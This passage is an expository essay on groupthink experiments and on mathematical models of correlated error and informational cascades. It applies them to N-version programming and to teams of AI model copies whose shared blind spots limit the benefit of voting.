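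In another experiment, the researchers gave some of the threatened, cohesive teams an excuse in case they performed poorly. These teams made better decisions than those without an excuse. Turner and Pratkanis see groupthink as an effort to protect the group's good image of itself, which is less necessary when the group has an excuse. This result is the best laboratory support for Janis's claim that self-esteem drives groupthink.

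In 1998, Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies, none of which tested the whole theory. The table gives his findings for each cause, including those from a related study of decision rules that was not designed to test groupthink.

| Cause in Janis's theory | Studies | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 7 | Two found no effect, one found the opposite effect, and four gave weak or mixed support |
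| Directive leadership | 5 | Four supported the theory and one gave mixed results |
| Poor decision procedures | 4 | Three gave some support and one found no effect |
| Stress or threat | 2 | Partial support |
| Insulation | 1 | Mixed |
| Homogeneity | 0 | Untested |

The evidence for directive leadership as a factor in groupthink is clearly stronger than the evidence for cohesion. In a 1994 study by Richardson, teams with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and more shielding of the group from unwelcome information. An earlier study by Fodor and Smith found that teams shared less information when their leader had a strong need for power. As Aldag and Fuller object, part of this effect is true by definition. But Leana's measure of private agreement avoids this problem, because a leader could discuss only one option and still convince everybody. The leaders in her study often failed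 to do so.

A group's procedure also seems to matter. Kameda and Sugimori (1993) found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority could decide. A team of people, or an operator running a team of AI copies, can change such a rule without changing how the members feel about one another.

Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relation between group cohesion and decision quality. Their data suggest that cohesion may harm decisions in large groups, and when it comes from members liking one another. Cohesion based on commitment to the task or pride in the group did not show the same pattern. Janis used "cohesion" for all three kinds, so opposing effects may cancel out in the average.

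A later experiment gave less support to the theory as a whole. Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in a study published in 2000, in which participants played roles in a decision. According to Aldag, only two of the predictions had significant results in the direction Janis expected, while seven had significant results in the opposite direction.

### Symptoms without the causes

Robert Baron (2005), in *So Right It's Wrong*, instead concluded from such results that the symptoms of groupthink are far more common than Janis thought. In experiments, ordinary groups of students who met minutes earlier suppress dissent, censor themselves, overrate their own side and become more extreme as they talk, even without a crisis, a domineering leader or strong attachment to the group. If the symptoms appear where most of the supposed causes are missing, those causes cannot be necessary.

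Baron proposed three conditions in their place: members identify with the group at least slightly, they can tell which view it favours, and they are not confident that they can solve the problem on their own. An ordinary seminar, jury or hospital committee could meet all three. Cohesion and stress may still strengthen the symptoms, but on this account they cannot explain why groupthink happens in one group and not another.

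Defenders of Janis can reply that Baron is describing something milder, since a few polite silences among students fall well short of the full syndrome Janis required. Esser, writing before Baron's article, argued that experimenters had often measured cohesion badly and that it was too early to abandon the theory. The tools for measuring groupthink were poor. One commercial questionnaire had five items for each of the eight symptoms, and the agreement among the items in each set scored between 0.02 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

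These replies protect the theory by narrowing it. If groupthink means only the full syndrome among people in a crisis, the laboratory evidence counts little against it, but the theory no longer explains the everyday failures that most people call groupthink. Baron's version covers those failures, but symptoms that appear in nearly every group can't easily explain why only some groups make terrible decisions.

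Baron's conditions are also easier to apply to AI agents than Janis's. An agent can usually see which view its peers favour, and it can be uncertain of its own answer. It is less clear whether it identifies with the group, although its instructions may tell it that it belongs to a team.

### Groups that overlook what one member knows

In the experiments so far, people mostly knew the answer, or at least had an opinion of their own, and then gave way. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied groups whose members had different information. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points. In some groups, every member read all eight. In others, each member read a different two, while all four read the good points of a weaker candidate,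 so the weaker candidate looked better to each of them. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can recognize the best option only by putting their information together.

When all members had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, compared with about 18% when some of the information was split among the members (a hidden profile). The groups were free to exchange what they knew, and nobody was pressing them to agree, but they talked mainly about what everyone had already read.

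Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up. For a fact that *n* members know, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ, which is about 76% for four members. Shared facts are more likely to come up even if no one hides anything, because more people can mention them.

Social reward can add to the imbalance, since listeners tend to think better of a speaker who tells them something they already know. But the larger obstacle may be each member's bias toward their own first preference. In an experiment published in 2003, Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt tested people individually. Participants read an incomplete set of facts, formed a preference, and then read an account of a discussion that contained all the facts. Many kept their first choice even though they now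 had enough information to see that it was wrong. They tended to judge facts that fitted their preference as more important and more believable.

Li Lu, Y. Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, with 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information that only one member had. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared information chose better. Groups that met face to face and groups that communicated by computer showed no clear difference, which suggests that the embarrassment of disagreeing in person is not the main cause.

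A hidden profile is mostly a case of shared error when judged by the separate-answer baseline, because most members prefer the wrong option before anybody speaks. But unlike the hospital reviewers, who all lack the same knowledge, the group as a whole has the information it needs. A member who holds a fact the others lack may not see that it matters, and so has no doubt to suppress, but a chair could still save the decision by asking each person to read out everything in their notes. Copies of an AI model can be in the same position if each has read different documents, and researchers have since given them the same kind of puzzle.

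### Groups that agree before they meet

*Biased Information Search in Group Decision Making*, by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Dieter Frey and colleagues (2000), reports experiments that came closer to studying a group whose members are simply alike. Participants first made a preliminary choice in a business case on their own. The researchers then put them into groups in which either all members had made the same choice or a minority had chosen differently. Each group could ask for further articles on the case, and could see beforehand whether an article supported or opposed a given option.

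The more members initially shared a preference, the more strongly their group favoured articles that supported it. Groups that contained a minority chose articles more evenly. The researchers knew from the earlier individual choices that the groups that agreed from the start had no dissenters to silence. These groups still searched for information in the biased way that Janis lists among the defects of groupthink.

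This experiment supplies some of the evidence missing from the historical cases. It suggests that similar opinions can lead directly to poor decision-making, even when no one holds back a doubt. It does not show that the search made the groups' decisions worse, since a group can look for evidence supporting a choice that happens to be right. But if the first choice is wrong, such a group is unlikely to find out. The same could be true of AI copies that all prefer one answer and then decide together which documents to read.

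### Real and appointed dissenters

Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate to guard against the harm that early agreement can do. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent would have the same effect as sincere dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the experimenter had told one person to argue for it. The sincere dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions than the devil's advocate did. In related work, Nemeth found that people who listened to a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

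A likely explanation is that when an opponent is sincere, people may wonder what they have missed. They have no such reason to wonder with an appointed critic, because they know the critic would have objected to any plan. Appointing one can even reassure the group that it has considered the other side.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested how well real disagreement and a devil's advocate counter the biased search for information, using employees and managers instead of students. Real disagreement made the search more balanced than a devil's advocate did. But a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with a single expert recommendation that nobody challenged. An organization that cannot find a sincere opponent therefore still seems to gain something by appointing a devil's advocate.

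Dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four candidates for a job. Groups whose members had all preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members preferred different candidates found the best one more often, even if none of them had preferred that candidate at first. These groups discussed the case more intensively, which brought out more of the scattered facts. Groups did better still if one member had favoured the best candidate from the beginning.

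Asch had similarly found that even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority helped others answer correctly. But the lone student in his experiment already knew the answer and only needed someone else to disagree with the majority, whereas nobody in the hidden profile experiment knew it. There, disagreement led the group to look harder at the information its members had.

In a team of AI copies, an operator can easily instruct one copy to attack a plan, but that copy is an appointed devil's advocate. Real dissent is harder to arrange because a copy must reach a different conclusion by itself, perhaps because it received different documents or happened to reason differently. The operator could keep that copy's first answer in the discussion rather than let the majority revise it out. Experiments with people support only a guess about whether AI agents also discount an objection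 when they know somebody ordered it.

### Suppressed, forgotten or never known

Asch's experiment isolates conformity better than any test of groupthink, because its control group shows what people would have answered alone. Most groupthink tests counted things such as solutions, facts mentioned or statements of disagreement, and a low count could mean either that members suppressed their objections or that they had none.

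Some studies, like those of Flowers and Leana, gave each member some facts of their own. Esser suggested that a member's failure to mention a known fact in such a study is an objective measure of self-censorship. The hidden-profile research casts doubt on that. A member may keep quiet about a fact because the leader has made it unwelcome, but also because the topic never came up or the fact seemed unimportant. To tell these reasons apart, an experimenter would have to ask members privately, during the task, what they were thinking of saying and why they had not said it.

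The people in these experiments also differ from those Janis wrote about. Aldag and Fuller complain that researchers had tested groupthink only on students with hypothetical or simulated problems, never on military planners, politicians or managers. Most groups met once, for about an hour, and had no history or future together. The experiments could therefore understate conformity, since nobody risked a career or a friendship by objecting, or overstate it, since people who have worked together for years may have learned how to disagree. Leana's result for teams with experience of working together suggests the second possibility, although her teams were made up of classmates.

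Hidden-profile studies have a different limitation, which is that experimenters deliberately give each member a misleading share of the facts. The studies show that groups do badly in this situation, but not how often real committees face it. When each member's facts support the right choice, talking mainly about what everyone knows does little harm.

Homogeneity is the condition that matters most for AI copies and the hardest to produce with people. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues assembled groups whose members shared an opinion on one business case, but even in the most uniform groups, people had learned different things in different ways and had different jobs, memories and habits of thought. Any of them might have noticed something the others had missed.

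## Mathematical models of shared error and of herding

How much a group gains from members who might notice different things depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Philosophers, political scientists and software engineers have modeled this for groups whose members answer separately, and economists have modeled it for people who answer in turn after seeing the earlier answers. The models below show how badly a group can do even when its members have no wish to be liked.

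### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these results in 1785. His theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that all members have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to choose correctly, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

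The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, nine tosses will occasionally give more tails than heads, but a thousand tosses practically never will.

Suppose that each of the nine hospital reviewers is right about 80% of plans and that their errors are independent. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(9, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of nine. Adding the chances for five through nine gives a 98.0% chance that the majority is right, so it is wrong on about one plan in fifty. A panel of three would be right 89.6% of the time. All nine would be wrong on about one plan in two million.

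The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why a secret ballot is not enough to make votes independent. People who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because the same things influence all of them, such as a witness's report, a method they all learned, or the heat in the room. If one person is wrong, it is more likely that something misled them, and therefore that the others are wrong too.

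### A gap that all nine share

Now suppose 10% of plans have a kind of flaw that none of the nine reviewers knows to look for, and all nine misjudge these plans. Each reviewer still judges 80% of all plans correctly, so each must judge 88.9% of the remaining plans correctly (0.8 ÷ 0.9). Their errors on the remaining plans are independent, and the majority judges 99.9% of those plans correctly. Because those plans are only 90% of the total, the majority judges 89.9% of all plans correctly.

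Each reviewer's individual record is unchanged, yet the panel now makes five times as many mistakes, and nine reviewers do barely better than three independent ones. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because they can only improve the result on plans outside the gap, where the majority is already almost always right. The panel's accuracy therefore cannot exceed 90%, however many reviewers it has.

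The gap also makes a unanimous vote less reliable. When errors are independent, 84% of wrong majorities are five to four. With the gap, almost 99% of the panel's mistakes are unanimous. A unanimous verdict is then right only 76% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer, while an eight-to-one verdict is almost certainly right. The lone dissenter is usually mistaken, but the disagreement shows that the plan lies outside the gap. Real gaps are seldom this complete, since a reviewer may get the right answer by luck. Still, a chair who suspects a shared gap has reason to trust a nine-to-zero vote less than an eight-to-one vote.

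### The effective number of members

A common way to express overlap is to ask how many independent members a group is worth. Suppose the reviewers each estimate how many hours the move to the new software will take, and the chair averages the estimates. Let each estimate have an error with variance *s*² (the average squared distance from its mean), and let *r* be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is then *s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. For *m* independent members it would be *s*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members:

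*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The group counts in full when its members' errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) and as one member when they are identical (*r* = 1). With *r* = 0.3, nine copies count for about 2.6 and 1,000 copies for about 3.3. The number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 3.33 when *r* = 0.3, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first few dozen copies. At the correlation of 0.68 found between runs of one model on forecasting questions, nine copies would count for 1.4.

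The formula describes the variance of an average, so it can mislead when a group votes. Consider two groups of 1,001 copies whose members are all right 80% of the time. Both groups have *r* = 0.3 and an effective number of 3.3. In the first group, every copy is right on about 55% of the questions, and on the rest each copy is right 56% of the time, independently of the others. With 1,001 votes, that slight advantage makes the majority almost certain to be right on those questions too, so the group is right more than 99.9% of the time overall. In the second group, all the copies are wrong on 7% of the questions and each is right 86% of the time on the others, so the group can be right at most 93% of the time.

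Kaniovski (2008) proves two theorems about juries whose members' votes are correlated. In the first, positive correlation makes the jury less reliable, and adding members can reduce its reliability further until the jury reaches a certain size. In the second, correlation has no effect on reliability for a family of cases. The average correlation is therefore not enough to predict how reliable a majority vote will be, because it doesn't show how often most members are wrong on the same question.

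### Correlated votes and shared evidence

Condorcet's optimistic conclusion can hold even when votes are somewhat correlated. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), Krishna Ladha considers voters whose opinions depend on a few dominant schools of thought. According to *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004), models of this kind still predict that the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated. The group just has to be larger than it would if the votes were independent.

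Suppose the nine reviewers come from three schools of thought, three from each, and members of the same school always agree. The panel then has three independent opinions and is right 89.6% of the time. As the chair recruits from new schools, the average correlation falls and the panel's accuracy approaches 100%, but recruiting more people from the same three schools leaves it at 89.6%. Free speech matters in this model because it lets more schools form. A team of AI copies is closer to a single school than to a panel drawn from several.

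Dietrich and List describe a limit that new schools of thought cannot remove. In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect has a separate clue to the truth, as if each had found something different at the scene of the crime. Real jurors all hear the same evidence in court and may not legally use any other. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene, that hair may mislead every juror.

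Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer will conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. Condorcet's independence assumption rules out this inference, because it implies that once the truth is known, the first ten votes give no information about the eleventh.

Dietrich and List therefore assume that jurors are independent only given the evidence. They also assume that each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with an ideal reader, who draws the best possible conclusion from that evidence. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal reader. But the ideal reader is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

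Suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases and each juror has an 80% chance of reading it as an ideal reader would. A single juror is then right in 74% of cases and a jury of nine in 88.4%, but no jury of any size exceeds 90%. When the evidence misleads, only jurors who misread it reach the right answer, so jurors who were better at reading evidence would make a wrong verdict more likely in those cases.

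The model also limits how much confidence a unanimous verdict can justify. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous guilty vote in this example would make guilt at most 90% likely, however large the jury, so a court that required 95% could never convict. In Condorcet's model, by contrast, a large enough unanimous jury can justify near certainty.

AI copies that read the same migration plan face this limit, and their training may add another. Dietrich and List's jurors misread the evidence in different ways, so a large majority corrects their individual errors. Copies of one model may tend to misread the same passage in the same way. Adding copies then brings the majority closer to that model's most common reading of the plan, which may not be the best one. A new document could overcome the first limit, but it would help with shared misreading only if the copies read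 it better than they read the plan.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that members are competent and that their errors are independent, but these premises are hard to justify together. Errors may well be independent across cases that share the same common influences, but in some sets of such cases the influences are misleading and members are usually wrong, so the competence premise fails. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no notion of probability justifies both premises at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a weaker premise, a tendency to competence. It requires, for example, that questions on which each member is right 60% of the time be at least as common as questions on which each is right 40% of the time. According to the encyclopedia, the claim that larger groups do better is defensible, but the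 claim that huge groups are infallible is not.

### Problems that are hard for everyone

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make programs safe by duplicating them. Running identical copies of a program protects against a broken computer, but *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that it gives no guarantee against design faults, because every copy contains the same ones. Engineers therefore had separate teams write their own versions of a program from one specification, and used the output that most versions agreed on. They hoped teams that never spoke to one another would make unrelated mistakes.

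Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope usually fails. They imagined a large population of programmers who might be asked to write the program. For each input, some proportion of them would write a version that fails on it, and this proportion measures how hard the input is. Even if a manager picks the programmers at random and keeps them apart, their programs will tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

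Their example uses two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another each lands tails 60% of the time. If someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under that condition, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independent coins would both land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so (0.4² + 0.6²) / 2, or 26%, of the time, even though neither coin affects the other. In general, the chance that two versions both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

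So the failure rate does not by itself determine whether errors are independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, no programmer fails on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programmers fail on each of the rest, which gives an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs, a more than hundred-thousandfold reduction. In the illustration, five versions reduce failures only about a hundredfold, and it takes seventeen to get below one failure in a billion.

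Adding versions can also do harm, because it makes the majority more likely to fail on any input that more than half of the programmers would get wrong. In another illustration, such inputs keep the failure rate above 5 in a million however many versions there are. In a third, seven is the best number of versions. In an extreme case, which Eckhardt and Lee consider perhaps highly unlikely, 60% of programmers fail on every input that causes any trouble, and a single program is safer than any vote. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of real difficulty and chose these numbers to show what could happen. Knight and Leveson later tested the independence assumption on real programs.

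Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation figure could capture all this. They found a condition under which a vote is, on average, at least as good as a single version. Roughly, inputs on which 40% of programmers fail must be at least as common as inputs on which 60% fail, and the same must hold for other pairs that add up to 100%, such as 30% and 70%. Philosophers later proposed a very similar condition for juries, called the tendency to competence.

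The model fits AI copies fairly well if the population of programmers is replaced by the range of answers that one model might give. Each copy's answer is a random draw from that range, and a question's difficulty is the share of draws that are wrong. Voting then corrects errors on questions the model usually gets right, but removes the occasional correct answer on questions it usually gets wrong. People in a mixed group have different weak points, so there may be few questions that nearly all of them get wrong. With copies of a single model, there are likely to be more questions that nearly all get wrong, and more that nearly all get right. This raises the variance of difficulty, and therefore the correlation between errors, even if the model is at least as accurate as the people.

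### How different methods help

If solutions fail together because the same problems are hard for everyone, one remedy is to use methods for which different problems are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model so that an input can be hard for programmers who use one method and easy for programmers who use another. They showed that diverse methods can reduce simultaneous failures, in theory even below the level expected if the versions failed independently.

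A change to the coin example shows how this is possible. Suppose one coin lands tails 40% of the time under the first condition and 60% under the second, and the other coin does the reverse. Both still land tails half the time overall, but they now land tails together only 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), because each is less likely to land tails when the other is more likely to. Two methods that are likely to fail on the same inputs don't provide this benefit, even if they look very different.

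Littlewood and colleagues distinguish diversity that managers leave to chance from diversity that they force. Managers can let separate teams work as they please and hope that people differ enough, or they can require differences, such as different programming languages. Using copies of a different AI model is a forced difference. It helps to the extent that the other model finds different questions hard, and an operator cannot assume that it does just because another company made it.

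The voting rule also matters. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to allocate methods for certain systems that need only one working version. For systems that need two working versions out of three, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can check in practice. Two agents from another model cannot outvote seven copies that share a blind spot, but a rule that lets a single objection stop a plan will also stop some good plans.

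Separating teams might make their mistakes less alike but also more numerous. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that this communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

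A cheaper remedy keeps the copies identical but varies their inputs. This can work because some software failures occur only under particular conditions. In a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines, the systems survived 82% of software failures because the two machines were often in slightly different states. Ammann and Knight repeated failed runs with slightly altered inputs and found that the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. By analogy, giving AI copies differently worded questions or different documents could expose a mistake that depends on the wording, but it would do little about a fact the model never learned.

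### How a herd forms without any wish for approval

When members answer one after another rather than separately, a group can go wrong even if their private impressions are independent and most of them are correct. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen through an informational cascade, in which a person who has seen what earlier people chose does best to choose the same, whatever their own information suggests.

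Suppose the hospital's reviewers announce their votes in turn. The plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Before the meeting, each reviewer has a private impression of it, and each impression is right 70% of the time, independent of the others. Reviewers hear the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. They care only about being right, and a reviewer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

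The first reviewer has only her own impression and votes accordingly. The second votes the same way if his impression matches her vote. If it does not, he has two conflicting impressions that are equally reliable, so he tosses a coin.

Now suppose that the plan is flawed. The first reviewer rejects it with a probability of 70%. The second then rejects it too with a probability of 85%, which is the 70% chance that he shares her impression plus half of the 30% chance that he does not. The first two votes can turn out in three ways:

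| First two votes | Probability if the plan is flawed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% | Everyone else rejects |
| Both approve | 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5% | Everyone else approves |
| One of each | 21% | The votes cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh |

The second row depends on what the third reviewer does. She has heard two approvals, but her own impression is that the plan is flawed. Two approvals occur 59.5% of the time when a plan is sound and 19.5% of the time when it is flawed. An unfavourable impression occurs 30% of the time when a plan is sound and 70% of the time when it is flawed. Multiplying the two probabilities in each case gives 0.179 for a sound plan and 0.137 for a flawed one, so she puts the probability that the plan is sound at about 57%. She approves it despite her own impression, which is reasonable given what she has heard.

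The fourth reviewer can work out that the third would have approved in any case, so her vote gives him no new information. He is in the same position she was in, so he approves too, as does everyone after him. The process starts over when votes split, so the chance that the herd eventually settles on the wrong option is 19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%.

A hundred more reviewers would not change this figure, because after the first few votes, reviewers' private impressions no longer affect what they say. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes this as a complete blockage of learning. If the same nine reviewers voted by secret ballot, the majority would be right 90% of the time, against 75% for the herd. A secret ballot of 101 reviewers would almost never be wrong.

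Cascades are also fragile, because members of even a long herd have only the first two votes and their own impressions to go on. After the group sees one piece of contrary evidence, as reliable as a single reviewer's impression, the next reviewer is again unsure enough to follow her own judgment. Asking one member to disclose her private notes can therefore be enough to break a unanimous herd of a thousand. But if the members share a blind spot, her notes will contain the same mistake.

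Herds also go wrong less often if reviewers who find the evidence balanced stick with their own impressions instead of tossing a coin. The second vote then always reveals what the second reviewer thinks, and a herd takes stronger evidence to start. The chance that it settles on the wrong option falls from about 25% to about 16%. Deutsch and Gerard's students, who held to their own judgments once they had written them down, may have helped their groups in a similar way.

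The model assumes that people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. If each reviewer said which part of the plan she had checked and what she had found, the others could combine the findings, and a cascade would be much less likely. The same is true of AI copies that use a common forum, where a copy learns more from reading nine sets of test results than from reading "approve" nine times.

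### What the separate answers would show

In each of these models a group can approve a flawed plan, and in several it can do so unanimously. The models differ in what an assistant would have found by asking each member separately beforehand. The table shows what typically happens when a group of nine is wrong, using the numbers from the examples above.

| Model | Separate answers when the group is wrong | Effect of adding many more members |
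|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (Condorcet) | Usually five wrong and four right | Errors all but disappear |
| A gap that everyone shares | Nearly always all nine wrong | Errors never fall below the size of the gap |
| Misleading evidence (Dietrich and List) | About seven wrong | Errors never fall below the chance that the evidence misleads |
| Varying difficulty (Eckhardt and Lee) | Most wrong, and more of them on harder questions | Errors remain on questions that most members get wrong |
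| Cascade (Bikhchandani and colleagues) | Often a majority right | Errors stay at about 25% |

Only a cascade can make the group's decision differ from what a count of the separate answers would have given. When the first two votes start a herd toward the wrong decision, an average of 5.4 of the nine reviewers had the right impression beforehand, and a secret ballot would have reached the right decision about three times out of four. The cascade model represents conformity through informational influence alone. A wish for approval could produce the same pattern, so comparing the decision with the baseline of separate answers cannot show why members gave way.

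The baseline also doesn't show what caused a shared error. An operator can test for a misleading document by giving some copies different evidence, and for a gap in training by asking other models or people the same question. If those models or people all fail too, the question may be hard.

Shared error and herding can affect the same team. Suppose nine copies are right 80% of the time, share a gap that makes them all wrong on 10% of questions, and answer in turn on a forum where each can read the earlier answers. On questions outside the gap, they herd onto the wrong answer about 7% of the time. The team is therefore wrong on about 16 questions in 100, ten because of the gap and six because of herding. If the operator instead collects the answers separately and takes the most common one, this removes nearly all of the herding errors but none of the errors caused by the gap.

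## Tests in which the members never communicate

Members who never see one another's answers cannot conform to them. If their mistakes still coincide more often than chance would predict, the cause must be something they shared before they answered, so tests without communication isolate the shared-error route. Such tests are equivalent to the assistant's record of the nine hospital reviewers' answers, with no meeting afterwards.

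Such a test does not show why the errors coincide, and sometimes the official answer is wrong. It also matters whether members who fail on the same question give the same wrong answer. If a group of nine adopts its most common answer, two members with the right answer win when the other seven all give different wrong answers, but lose when the seven give the same one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

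The best-known test of this kind used human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) gave one specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program alone and was told not to discuss it with the others. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 yes-or-no results on a test differed from those of a reference program that had passed several million tests.

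Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, that would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Programs written on different campuses also failed on the same tests, so the overlap was not due to students on one campus sharing a teacher. One Irvine program failed on 936 tests, including all 323 that one Virginia program failed. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test. The student with the most experience in this type of programming, who had worked at two major laboratories, also made several of the same mistakes as other students.

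About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the specification required. Others missed one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

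### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped propose voting among separately written programs, criticized the experiment for years, as did three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had followed no disciplined process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also thought a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. Their own later study of six programs found very few identical faults.

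Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented their results. Their programs had failed on 0.07% of tests on average, a lower rate than any published for the UCLA experiments. The 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. The experiment's specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer, whereas the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which made the programs more alike.

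According to the reply, counting identical faults also doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input and programs with the same fault can fail on different inputs. The cosine mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested this on twenty other programs and also rejected independence.

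Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if the majority make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result when one is needed has failed too. That is true of a flight computer, but for a committee the difference between a wrong result and no result matters, because when members give different wrong answers, the chair can at least see that something is wrong.

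The reply makes a convincing case that these programs did not fail independently. It does not establish how much a stricter process would reduce the overlap in failures, because nobody had compared processes in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson also did not conclude that voting is useless. A vote among three of their programs failed on about 40 tests in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one test in a million.

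### The same specification, given to AI

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry check. The models, released in 2025 and 2026, included Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 to 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares the two experiments. The figures for independent votes follow from the other numbers in each study.

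| Result in a million tests | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures of a three-program vote | About 40 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students on average and failed together on fewer tests, but they gained much less from voting. Voting cut failures by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs and only about 3 for the agents', because the agents' joint failures involved many programs at once. A three-program vote can fail only if at least two of its programs do, so an average of 131 failures per vote implies that, on average, more than a quarter of the 48 programs failed together on those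 429 tests.

The benefit also varied greatly between teams. Of the 17,296 possible teams of three programs, 11,844 never failed, while the rest failed repeatedly because of the common faults. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. The specification has been public since 1986, so the models may have seen it in training. The test also used different models, some of them related, rather than copies of one model.

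### Different models with the same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests let researchers compare many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

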